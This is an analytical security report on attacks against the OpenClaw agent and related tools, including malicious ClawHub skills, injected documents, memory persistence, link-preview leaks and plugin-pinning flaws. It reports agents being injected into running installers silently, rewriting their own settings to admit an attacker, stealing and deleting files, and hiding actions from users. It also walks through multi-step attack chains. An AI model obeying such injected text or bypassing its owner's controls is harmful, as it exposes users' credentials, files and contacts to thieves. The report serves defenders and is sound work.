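A stolen Telegram session is especially serious for an OpenClaw user who talks to the assistant through Telegram, because the attacker may be able to send the assistant instructions from the user's account.

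Trend Micro observed the malware show a fake dialogue box that asked for the user's password, then request permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might have already granted this permission. The malware packed the stolen material into an archive and uploaded it, but left nothing behind to restart it later.

Trend Micro was surprised that its samples ignored .env files, where developers often keep the keys to paid AI services. OpenSourceMalware lists these files among the malware's likely targets. Both could be right, since Antiy compared several samples and found that they differed mainly in the types of file they stole.

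### Who ran the command

In Koi's example, the prerequisite told the reader to copy a script and "paste it into Terminal". An agent with a shell tool can run a script without pasting it into a window, so the attackers evidently wrote this instruction for a person. OpenSourceMalware called the campaign ClawHub's version of ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to copy a harmful command and run it themselves. Antiy also concluded that the attackers chose to deceive the user rather than make OpenClaw do the downloading.

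Other accounts describe a larger role for the agent. Meller describes the outside page as "designed to get the agent to run a command". The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* summarises VirusTotal as finding that the skills instructed the agent to download malware, although VirusTotal had written that they instructed users.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how a skill called "yahoofinance" uses the agent to persuade the user. The agent treats the skill's text as legitimate instructions and tells the user that the helper program is necessary. The user trusts the agent and runs the command, which they might have ignored on an unfamiliar website. Meller adds that even an agent without a shell can do harm this way, by presenting a malicious prerequisite as "the standard install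 step".

OpenClaw can only restrict commands that the agent runs, so the route an attack takes matters. Malware from a fake helper that a sandboxed agent installs starts inside the sandbox, but if the agent persuades the owner to paste the command into Terminal, the malware starts directly on the owner's machine, outside every limit set for the agent.

### How two models handled the instruction

Trend Micro studied 39 skills that required a fake command-line tool and pointed to a website for it. OpenClaw could visit the website, read the installation command and run it without the user copying or pasting anything, unless the model refused. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model from OpenAI, either installed the tool silently or kept asking the user to install it.

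The silent installation is a full case of prompt injection, because the model followed an attacker's instruction using the user's access. When GPT-4o instead repeatedly prompted the user to do the installation, the attacker's text had still changed the model's behaviour, but the attack then depended on the user agreeing. Both routes ended with the fake password box, so even the silent installation required the attackers to deceive the user.

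Trend Micro doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so its results show what can happen but not how often. Opus 4.5's refusal is limited evidence that it would resist other malicious skills, because it often carried out obviously hostile instructions in SKILL-INJECT, and a demand to install an unknown program from an outside website is one of the easier attacks to recognise.

ClawHavoc was mainly ordinary deception of people, delivered through files that an agent might also obey or repeat. The instructions in Koi's report addressed people, gave separate steps for Windows and Mac users, and could deceive anyone who read them on ClawHub, with or without an agent. Trend Micro presents the campaign as a shift from deceiving humans to manipulating agents, which seems to overstate the change. Nobody has published a count of infections by route, so this judgement rests on the wording of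 the skills.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger sample. Of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public ClawHub repositories, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. They describe this as conventional malware delivered in a new way. Only 12 skills tried to take control of the agent itself. One of these opened with a rule that forbade the agent to explain what it was doing and told it only to run the listed commands.

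However, two accounts published 81% of the sample, so it mostly reflects what a few attackers did and probably includes many of the skills Koi had already found. Guo and colleagues also use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. They report that it is nearly absent from their sample, but their main example of prompt injection adapted from phishing emails is a skill with a fake prerequisite. The same text can be phishing or prompt injection, depending on whether a person or an agent acts on it.

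A model that resists injection better could refuse to install the fake helper and warn the user about it, but it couldn't protect a user who reads the skill's page on ClawHub and runs the command before the agent has loaded the skill.

### Skills that hid the attack in code

Koi found six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Three of them also used a fake prerequisite, a program called "AuthTool". These three may belong to ClawHavoc, because their Mac instructions fetched malware from the same server as the main campaign, and OpenSourceMalware treats them as part of one operation. The other three did not depend on users installing anything else.

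Two of these, "better-polymarket" and "polymarket-all-in-one", offered a search tool for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The search code appeared to work, but the attacker had added a line to the market lookup function, around line 180, that fetched a command from an outside server and ran it. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command for a reverse shell. A reverse shell makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker, who can then run commands on it.

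The backdoor started during a normal search, so a user could trigger it by asking the agent about a market. A cautious reader who checked only the installation steps would have found nothing wrong, and the model had no suspicious request to refuse. The backdoor also gave the attacker more control than AMOS would have. AMOS collects and sends a fixed list of items, while a reverse shell lets the attacker look around and decide what to do next.

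The last skill, "rankaj", posed as a weather assistant. Antiy found that it fetched real forecasts from a public weather service. It also read `~/.clawdbot/.env`, a file in the folder that OpenClaw used under its earlier name, and sent the contents to an outside web address. The file holds credentials for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI. In some set-ups, it may also hold the tokens that connect the assistant to messaging apps.

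The skill stole the credentials using only its own JavaScript, which read one file and made one web request. Both operations are routine. A legitimate weather skill might read its access key from a settings file and send it to the weather service. The theft differs only in which credentials are sent and where. Because the skill doesn't download a second program, an antivirus engine that looks for known harmful programs has nothing to match.

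The skill didn't need a password prompt or special privileges either, because the file was in a known place and the script inherited the user's permission to read it. The stolen keys would work from any computer until the owner revoked them, even if the skill had been uninstalled.

Li and colleagues describe the whole campaign as directing agents to find credentials and send them out. That description fits the weather skill, but with the 335 skills in Koi's main group, the downloaded program did the stealing.

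### Why the totals differ

Other researchers were counting at the same time, and their totals differ widely. The first reports were small. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* cites an early OpenSourceMalware count of at least 14 skills, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230 for January 27 to February 1. The main figures cover different things:

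| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 314 | Skills from one account, hightower6eu, by February 2 |
| Koi Security | 341 | All malicious skills in its first audit of ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills from seven accounts, up to about February 2 |
| Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository by February 5, from 12 accounts |
| Koi Security | 824 | All malicious skills it had found by February 16 |
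| Trend Micro | 39 | Skills it analysed, with "a high degree of overlap" with Koi's 341 |
| Trend Micro | over 2,200 | Malicious skills it identified on GitHub |

These numbers can't be added together because Koi and OpenSourceMalware largely counted the same skills. For example, OpenSourceMalware lists 28 near-identical copies of an "auto-updater" skill, 26 of which are also in Koi's list. OpenSourceMalware's total is probably higher because it kept counting for another day or two while the uploads continued.

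OpenSourceMalware's count of 386 skills is a little uncertain. Its text describes a first group of 28 skills and a second group of 386, but the 386 in its table includes skills from the first group's accounts, so adding the two groups would count some skills twice. OpenSourceMalware also marks three skills in its first list as not malicious.

Antiy's total is harder to reconcile with Koi's, since it is larger and eleven days older. Neither company explains the difference, but Antiy searched the registry's history, which includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, and attributed 677 packages to hightower6eu alone. It may also have separately counted packages that Koi would have treated as versions of one skill.

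Trend Micro does not explain how it reached its figure of 2,200. It found copies of the ClawHub skills on other skill sites and in OpenClaw's own GitHub repository, so the total may include many duplicates.

Later papers have muddled these numbers further. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 packages as roughly 20% of listed skills, although ClawHub had stopped listing most of them by the time Antiy published. *ASTELD* (2026) credits Koi's 824 to Bitdefender, a different security company that made its own estimate.

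Removal was slow and incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Steinberger told the researcher behind OpenSourceMalware's report that he had too much to do to address the problem. According to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*, he soon added a way to report skills, and the project turned to VirusTotal for scanning. Even so, *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of threats from agent skills, listed two of the three AuthTool skills as still available. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, now describes these campaigns as an early wave.

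### Downloads and victims

OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to the account hightower6eu, or about 20 for each of the 354 skills it had counted there. Antiy found 14,285 downloads for 60 skills from another account, or about 238 each. Those 60 skills were still online when Antiy published.

A download doesn't mean that a person installed the skill, let alone ran the prerequisite. Security companies were downloading skills in bulk to examine them, which may have raised the counts. The counts are also easy to manipulate. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test in which the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the popularity of his own backdoored skill and got many users to download it. Li and colleagues write that the ClawHavoc attackers also inflated downloads and ratings, but neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware reports this.

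In the main campaign, a download led to infection only if the user or the agent then installed the fake helper. On a Mac, the victim also had to dismiss warnings and type a password into the fake box. Koi, OpenSourceMalware, VirusTotal and Trend Micro give no number of infected computers and identify no victim. Some infections probably occurred, given thousands of downloads and a method that had worked well elsewhere, but the published evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many.

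## Documents and messages that redirect OpenClaw

An indirect injection only requires the agent to read something, whereas ClawHavoc's victims had to install a skill and, in most cases, a fake helper program. In early 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, used one document to make OpenClaw accept commands from a stranger on Telegram. They then used the agent to steal and delete files and to install malware.

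### From a document to a Telegram bot

The scenario in Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* begins with an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer with a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. She talks to it through her company's Slack. She has also connected it to Google Workspace, using a built-in skill, so it can read her email, calendar and documents. The attack has five steps:

1. **The content.** The attacker's document opens with ordinary business text and has hostile instructions further down. The employee gives the agent a task that involves the document, and OpenClaw puts the text in the context window.
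2. **The setting.** The model follows the instructions and adds a Telegram connection to OpenClaw's configuration. The document supplies the access token of a bot that the attacker created earlier, and it names the attacker's account as a permitted sender.
3. **The channel.** OpenClaw connects to the bot, and the attacker receives a message confirming that it works. The attacker can now type requests in Telegram, and OpenClaw carries them out.
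4. **The files.** The attacker asks for a list of the files on the desktop. The agent then finds files, sends their contents to an outside server and deletes the originals.
5. **The malware.** The attacker tells the agent to download and run an implant made with Sliver, a tool for controlling computers remotely.

The text in step 1 can arrive in a shared Google document. Zenity Labs notes that an email, a calendar invitation, a web page or a message in a shared chat could also carry it.

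Step 2 needs both values. A Telegram bot is an account that a program operates, and the token lets OpenClaw operate the attacker's bot. But according to OpenClaw's security guide, an unknown sender gets a pairing code by default, and the agent ignores the sender's messages until the owner approves the code. The agent made that approval unnecessary by adding the attacker to the permitted senders.

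The prompt injection has to work only once. After step 2, the attacker's requests arrive through a configured channel from an authorised account, just as the employee's do, so training the model to ignore commands in documents doesn't protect against them. The model might still refuse a request that looks harmful in itself, but listing the files on a desktop is a normal task for an assistant. After step 5, the attacker no longer needs the model and can keep control of the computer even if the employee uninstalls OpenClaw.

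Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't open a link or approve anything, though she does have to give the agent a task that involves the document. The company's Slack administrators would see nothing unusual afterwards, since the attacker communicates over Telegram.

The demonstration shows that this sequence is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Zenity Labs withheld the hostile text and doesn't report how many attempts it made. It also claims that changing the model would make no material difference. That seems too strong, because models vary so much in their resistance to injection, though the choice of model probably matters much less once the Telegram channel exists.

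### How OpenClaw restricted changes to its settings

Zenity Labs writes that the attack needed no software vulnerability, since every step used a feature of OpenClaw. Under the project's rules, prompt injection alone doesn't count as a vulnerability. In May 2026, however, OpenClaw's developers published an advisory on a closely related weakness and rated it high severity.

OpenClaw's `gateway` tool lets an agent change OpenClaw's configuration. The developers had listed the settings that a model must not change, but according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, they did not keep the list up to date as OpenClaw gained new settings. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore change settings for command execution, network traffic or credential forwarding, and the changes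 could survive a restart.

Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule. A model can now use this tool to change only a few settings, such as some that control prompts and how the agent responds to mentions in group chats. The tool rejects changes to any other setting, so new settings are protected until the developers choose to allow changes to them. The advisory is consistent with the developers' general position on injection, because the old list was an explicit boundary between the model and the owner, and an injected model could cross it.

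The new rule should stop an agent from adding a Telegram channel through the `gateway` tool, but not from editing the configuration file directly if it has an unrestricted shell. Zenity Labs doesn't disclose which method its agent used, and the advisory doesn't mention Zenity, so it is unclear whether version 2026.4.23 would have blocked the demonstration. The developers also advise owners to deny the `gateway` tool entirely to agents that handle untrusted content.

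### Text that returns in later sessions

A hostile line in MEMORY.md can reappear in later sessions because OpenClaw reloads the file. The same is true of SOUL.md, which defines the agent's identity, tone and behavioural limits. Zenity Labs reports that OpenClaw includes SOUL.md in every interaction.

OpenClaw marks a web page as external when the agent reads it, but a line that the agent copies from the page into MEMORY.md loses that label and comes back as part of the agent's own notes. MITRE (2026), the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found in February that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

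SOUL.md is probably more useful to an attacker than the file of notes about the user's preferences. An owner would put standing instructions in SOUL.md, so an attacker's instruction would look less out of place there.

Zenity Labs used the Telegram bot to have the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that modified SOUL.md every two minutes. The task added an instruction for the agent to fetch further orders from the attacker's server. The attacker could then change those orders by changing what the server returned, without sending another message through Telegram.

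Even if the owner removed the Telegram bot and cleaned SOUL.md, the task would restore the hostile text within two minutes. Restarting OpenClaw wouldn't stop the task, because Windows runs it. The owner would have to delete the task before repairing the file. If the Sliver implant had also run, the attacker could still use it to put everything back.

HiddenLayer, another AI security company, reached a similar result with a web page. According to MITRE's summary, the page abused the control tokens that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input, and the model called the command tool without telling the user. The resulting script added instructions to future system prompts, which let the attacker send new commands from a remote server. OpenClaw's filter for forged speaker markers targets the formats of common self-hosted models, so it may not cover the tokens in HiddenLayer's test.

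OpenClaw's developers treat the memory files as trusted, and their security policy excludes reports of attacks that require write access to local files such as MEMORY.md. That exclusion is reasonable if the attacker already controls the computer, but in these demonstrations the attacker supplied only text, and the agent had the write access.

### Links that leak without a click

An attacker can also steal data without changing any file or setting. The password link in Claude's web interface worked only if the user clicked it. Many messaging services automatically open links to prepare a preview, so the user doesn't need to click.

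PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how a hostile instruction in a page or document can make agents such as OpenClaw leak private data. After reading the instruction, the agent sends its owner a reply containing a link to the attacker's server, with private data added to the end of the address. When the reply appears in the chat, the messaging service requests that address to get a title and picture for the link preview. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log.

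The leak only requires the agent to reply to its owner. The agent doesn't need permission to write to anyone else, and it doesn't have to contact the attacker's server itself. Slack's own crawler, for example, requests the link in the reply, so a firewall that lets the agent's computer reach only Slack would not stop the leak. The user may notice the strange link, but only after the data has been sent.

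The method suits short secrets better than whole files because an address can hold only a limited amount of text. It also works only with data that the model has in its context window or can look up. An example in PromptArmor's log contained a name and an API key, a credential that gives a program access to an online service and can be more valuable to a thief than a long document.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was vulnerable in its default Telegram set-up. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the other affected combinations.

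The technique is older than OpenClaw. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described it for Slack apps in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red, which Willison (2024) discussed that August under the same title. Rehberger showed Slack's request arriving in a server log and warned that invisible characters could hide the stolen data from the user. PromptArmor applied the technique to OpenClaw and opened a public page where people could test their own agents.

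The Hacker News (2026) cites PromptArmor's work as evidence that OpenClaw's injection risks are "not hypothetical". The leak does work on real products, but the public page recorded previews from people who had chosen to test their systems, and PromptArmor doesn't identify a victim or an attack by criminals. Such an attack could be hard to notice because the preview request looks like any other, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred.

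Owners can turn off link previews for Telegram by setting `linkPreview: false` in OpenClaw's settings. PromptArmor reports that its test page stopped receiving data after this change. Slack gives app developers similar options for each message. Even with previews off, the user could still leak the data by clicking the link.

### Private messages as a route in and as data to steal

Many people connect OpenClaw to a messaging account so it can handle their messages. Those messages often come from other people, so they can contain hostile instructions. The messages also contain much of what an attacker would want to steal.

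OpenClaw's pairing rule blocks strangers who write to the agent directly, but it doesn't cover everything the agent reads. Anyone can send the owner an email, which the agent will read if the owner asks for a summary of the inbox. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* describes a test by the security company Varonis in which a single email could get an agent to forward mock cloud credentials and customer data to an outside address.

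Group chats can also expose the agent to injected instructions. The list of permitted senders controls who can trigger the agent, but by default OpenClaw also gives the model quoted replies and earlier messages from people who are not on the list. If a permitted user replies to a stranger's message and asks the agent about it, the model receives the stranger's words. Owners can change this default with the `contextVisibility` setting.

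Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* shows how an attacker can hide instructions from the victim in objects attached to a message. Bansal lists shared contacts and location pins among these objects. OpenClaw passed their contents to the model without marking them as untrusted. Its developers fixed this in version 2026.4.23 by giving the text the same warning label as other external content.

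Chat histories are worth stealing because people share addresses, travel dates, passwords and confidential work in private messages. According to OpenClaw's published trust model, an unsandboxed agent can by default read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway, including other users' transcripts. One successful injection can therefore expose people who never spoke to the affected agent.

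An attacker can also send messages from the owner's WhatsApp or email account. Friends and colleagues trust the owner's name, so a request for money or a link to malware is more convincing. If the recipient also has an agent, the message could carry an injection to it. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a scenario in which an agent researches a topic for a social media post, reads a hidden instruction on a web page and publishes the owner's secrets in the post.

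### An example with a holiday flat

Suppose Daniel rents out a holiday flat. His agent can read his email and send WhatsApp messages from his account. It also holds a year of his chats with guests and cleaners, which include the code for the key box and the dates when the flat is empty. The agent has no shell or browser, and Daniel has turned off link previews.

A thief sends Daniel what looks like a booking enquiry. In a note below it, the thief asks the agent to send the key code and the next empty dates to a new cleaner's phone number. When Daniel asks the agent to summarise his new email, it reads the enquiry, finds the details in the chat history and sends them to the number. Daniel then receives an accurate summary.

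Preventing the agent from messaging anyone except Daniel would stop this theft. Even if the model followed the note, it could only repeat the code to Daniel, who already knows it. The agent could still read his email, search his chats and draft replies for him to send.

Taking away the email or the chat history would also stop the theft, but Daniel would lose more of what he wanted from the assistant. Telling the model to write only to Daniel wouldn't be reliable, because the thief's note could make the model ignore that instruction, so the software that sends messages has to enforce the limit.

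The limit also has to cover indirect ways of sending. If link previews were on, the agent could put the key code in a link to the thief's server, and even a reply to Daniel would leak it. A malicious connector could leak messages without involving the model, as postmark-mcp did by secretly copying users' outgoing email.

### Injection and conventional flaws in MITRE's cases

The thief in this example exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions in text. Other attacks on OpenClaw exploit ordinary software flaws and would work with any model. MITRE investigated four cases from January and February 2026 that show why this difference matters for repairs.

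| Case | How the attacker got in | Did the model have to follow hostile instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces | Owners had left control pages open to the internet | Only to run commands; the researcher could read credentials in the configuration |
| Poisoned skill | A hidden instruction in a skill on ClawHub | Yes |
| CVE-2026-25253 | A crafted link that stole a login token | No |
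| Remote control through a web page | HiddenLayer's indirect injection | Yes |

A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could get some credentials from the configuration file and also used the chat interface to make the agent run commands with full control of its container. The model followed a stranger's requests, which it received through an interface meant for the owner. Closing that interface to outsiders would stop the attack without any change to the model.

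The poisoned skill combined both kinds of weakness. Its hidden instruction was a direct injection, and a flaw in the registry's API made the skill look popular. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but this appears to be O'Reilly's test with inflated downloads, so the number doesn't measure how many people ran the skill.

MITRE's claim of novelty is less convincing than its descriptions of the cases. It counts seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but also reports that attackers or researchers had already used or demonstrated all the techniques elsewhere. Some entries in its table, such as malicious links and attacks through compromised websites, are much older than AI agents.

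### The stolen Gateway token

The third flaw, CVE-2026-25253, contrasts most clearly with prompt injection. OpenClaw's owner can manage the Gateway through a web page called the Control UI. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how an attacker could use that page to take over the computer.

A link to the Control UI could include a Gateway address. The page accepted any address in the link, connected to it immediately and sent the owner's login token. An attacker could therefore put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when the owner opened it.

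Most Gateways accept connections only from the same computer, so the token alone would usually be of little use to someone elsewhere. But the Gateway didn't check which website had started a connection, so a malicious page open in the owner's browser could connect to the local Gateway and log in with the stolen token. GitLab warns in its advisory database that restricting the Gateway to local connections did not prevent the attack.

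The token gave the attacker administrator rights. depthfirst used these rights to turn off the approval prompts and move command execution out of the sandbox, then ran a command on the host. The attack took milliseconds after the owner visited the page. OpenClaw's approvals and sandbox failed because anyone with the login that protected them could turn them off.

The attacker didn't have to persuade a model, so a more resistant model would have made no difference. The Hacker News reports that the developers fixed the code in version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, and that the flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The Control UI now asks the owner to confirm a new Gateway address before it connects. Owners whose token may have leaked also need to replace it, because updating the software doesn't invalidate a stolen token.

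Sources that track exploitation had no confirmed cases involving this flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) did not list it as known to be exploited and gave an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. However, depthfirst had published enough detail for others to repeat the attack on installations that had not been updated.

Some later flaws combine a coding error with a manipulated model. GitLab's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (2026) describes a July flaw that let the model choose a local address to which OpenClaw would send the Gateway's credentials. An injection could influence that choice, but the attacker would also need a program listening on the same computer to receive them. The developers treated the forwarding as a vulnerability and restated that authenticated owners, installed plugins and intended local commands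 remain trusted.

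## Extensions that change after review: postmark-mcp, brand-landingpage and Plugin4Shell

A review of a skill covers only the text and code that the reviewer saw. Suppose a company's security team approves a skill on Monday and an employee's agent loads it on Friday. If somebody changes the skill in between, the agent may follow instructions that nobody at the company has read. The check-to-use gap is this interval between review and use.

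Approval of a skill remains valid only if neither the files in its package nor the outside content they instruct the agent to fetch has changed. A publisher can change the files by releasing a new version. Whoever controls an outside page can rewrite it without touching the package. Software meant to keep the agent on the approved version can also install a different one by mistake. The same risks apply to MCP servers and plugins, which are packages that can bundle skills, MCP servers and other additions to an agent.

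### postmark-mcp: one added line

In September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak published postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The package was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to his own address.

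If a user asked the agent to email an invoice to a customer, the model wrote a normal tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The server added the hidden recipient, passed the message to Postmark and reported to the model that the email had been sent. The customer couldn't see the extra recipient, and the report gave the model no sign of one.

The attacker didn't need prompt injection, because the theft happened in the server's code after the model had finished its part. A firewall on the user's computer would probably not have stopped the copies, because they left through Postmark, the service the user had chosen. The copies could still show up in the email logs, where Koi advises users to look for the address.

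Some of the copied emails could have given the attacker access to other accounts, because companies often use services like Postmark to send password resets, and a reset link can let whoever uses it first take over the account. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding email until users removed them.

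### A clean history of about two days

If the reported dates are right, the developer of postmark-mcp released all 15 clean versions in about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to September 17. Koi implies a much longer history, describing the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work and warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

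The fifteen clean versions are therefore weak evidence of how long anyone had relied on the package. The malicious version was available for about eight days before Koi's report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates to September 25. It may have been the first version many users installed, in which case the check-to-use gap played no part in their loss.

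Checking the publisher could also have protected those users. The developer had copied code from Postmark's official GitHub project and published it under the same name. Postmark said it had no connection with the npm package, according to Paubox, an email company. The developer's real name and established GitHub profile, which Koi emphasizes, did not make him a representative of Postmark.

### The estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

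Koi observed the added line, the address it used and the package's download count. It did not observe how many emails reached that address. Its widely repeated figure of 3,000 to 15,000 a day comes from this calculation:

1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

The number of downloads is the only measured value. Koi assumed the others and called the result a guess. If 5% of the downloads were in active use and each organisation sent five emails a day through the server, the same calculation would give a total of 375 emails a day.

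The download figure is also a poor basis for the estimate. Koi reports 1,500 downloads "every single week", but The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643, so the package can't have kept up that rate for even two weeks. As is usual on npm, some downloads came from automated systems or from people who fetched the package more than once, and some may have been clean versions. The estimate also treats each active download as a separate organisation. The true number of stolen emails could be well below the estimated range, though the published evidence doesn't rule out a higher number.

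### brand-landingpage: the same package, a different page

An attacker can also change what a skill does without releasing a new version. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by AIR, a company that sells security for agent extensions, describes an earlier test in which AIR built a malicious skill called brand-landingpage and watched it spread. The skill sent agents to an outside web page. In June 2026, after the package had passed review and gained users, AIR altered the page without changing the package.

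In a skill like this, SKILL.md tells the agent to fetch the page. The page is harmless during the review, so even a careful reviewer who opens the link finds nothing wrong. Once the owner changes the page, every agent that follows the link receives the new text.

Scanning the package again would not reveal the change, because its files are identical to the ones the reviewer approved. The Polymarket skills on ClawHub also fetched commands from an outside server, but a reviewer could find the line of code that ran them. A link to a page of instructions is harder to judge, since many legitimate skills link to documentation on the web.

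The attack combines features of direct and indirect injection, because the hostile text is on a page the agent retrieves, but the skill's author sent the agent to that page. A model may therefore give the page some of the authority it gives an installed skill, though AIR's test doesn't measure this.

### The claim of 26,000 agents

AIR says it "seized control of over 26,000 agents" in this way. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) repeats the number and attributes it to the company. Nobody outside AIR appears to have confirmed it. The total could vary widely depending on whether it counts installations, visits to the page or agents that carried out the new instruction.

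The phrase "seized control" also overstates the test result, because AIR's harmless payload only collected email addresses. An agent that gives away an email address has followed an instruction from the altered page, but it might have refused to run an unknown program, or its software might have asked the user first. The July 2026 attack on skills.sh, by contrast, targeted SSH keys and cloud credentials.

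AIR was launching a managed skill registry at the time, so it had a commercial interest in showing that open marketplaces are dangerous. Its number may still be correct, but that interest is a good reason to want independent evidence. The weakness exists whatever the number is, because anyone who controls a page can change it after a review.

### What a pinned version promises

To prevent unreviewed changes, a marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version. Many plugins are stored in Git, which records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Git calculates a 40-character hash for each commit from its contents and history, so a commit that changes any file has a different hash.

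A reviewer can therefore approve one commit and put its hash in the marketplace's catalogue. The agent should install that commit even if the plugin's owner later publishes something else. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's Copilot documentation describes pinned installations as immune to later changes in the plugin's code repository.

In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't fully enforce this guarantee. The four coding agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit they received. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on September 17.

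The missing check mattered because Git can treat a commit hash as a branch name. A repository's owner can create branches, which are named lines of development, and point them at any commit. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash. If a request matches both, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controlled the repository could therefore make an agent install different code under the approved hash. The catalogue would still be correct, and the agent would report a successful installation.

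Gemini CLI had a different version of the problem. It fetched the right commit but then selected it by an ambiguous name, which an attacker could make refer to other code.

Constantin describes the fix as one line of code. After Git checks out the files, the agent compares the hash of the checked-out commit with the pinned hash and stops if they differ. The check has to be in the agent because the marketplace can't check which files end up on the user's computer.

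### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker had to control the plugin's repository. The attacker could be the original author, someone who had stolen the author's login or someone who had taken over the repository. AIR claims that such takeovers had already affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents, but these figures also come from its own research.

For three of the four products, the attack also depended on where the plugin was stored. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub pointed to this restriction when asked about Copilot. It says the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. A Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub is therefore protected against this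 method, even if Copilot itself isn't fixed. The restriction doesn't help with Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" and says that it left millions of agents vulnerable. The attack is zero-click only for users who have already installed the plugin. The marketplace must then change its pin, for example after approving a harmless update. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so they would install the attacker's code without asking the user. New users could also receive the code, but only by installing the plugin themselves.

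The claim about millions of agents seems to be based on how many people use the four products. Fewer of them would have had a plugin from a host that allowed the attack, and AIR doesn't estimate how many. AIR built working attacks against all four products, which shows that the flaw was real but not that criminals used it.

### Which products have a fix

| Product | Repair | What the developer has made public |
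|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released June 16 | The release notes don't mention the flaw |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the repair on August 12 | The list of changes includes a check of pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | GitHub says its platform blocks branch names that imitate hashes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to Antigravity |

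When Digital Matters checked the four vendors' pages on September 27, it found no official advisory about the flaw, and nobody had assigned it a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software vulnerability. For Claude Code, the evidence for the repaired version is AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

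Google's replacement, Antigravity, doesn't have the kind of plugin pinning that the attack exploits, according to Help Net Security. The attack therefore doesn't work there, but Antigravity also has no such pin to keep a plugin on its reviewed version.

AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, though it argues in the same report that no marketplace can fully solve the problem. Its filter may explain the difference, but the claim that customers were unaffected is AIR's own.

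### What each remedy covers

The three cases need different fixes. The table assumes that a reviewer has approved a harmless version and the attacker changes something afterwards.

| Remedy | postmark-mcp | brand-landingpage | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the version | Keeps the user on the clean version | No effect, because the package doesn't change | Fails, because the attack bypasses the pin |
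| Verify installed files against the pin | Adds little, because 1.0.16 was a genuine release | No effect, unless the check includes the outside page | Stops the attack |
| Review again when the package changes | Could reveal the added line before the user updates | Nothing in the package prompts a new review | Reviewers see the approved commit while the agent installs another |
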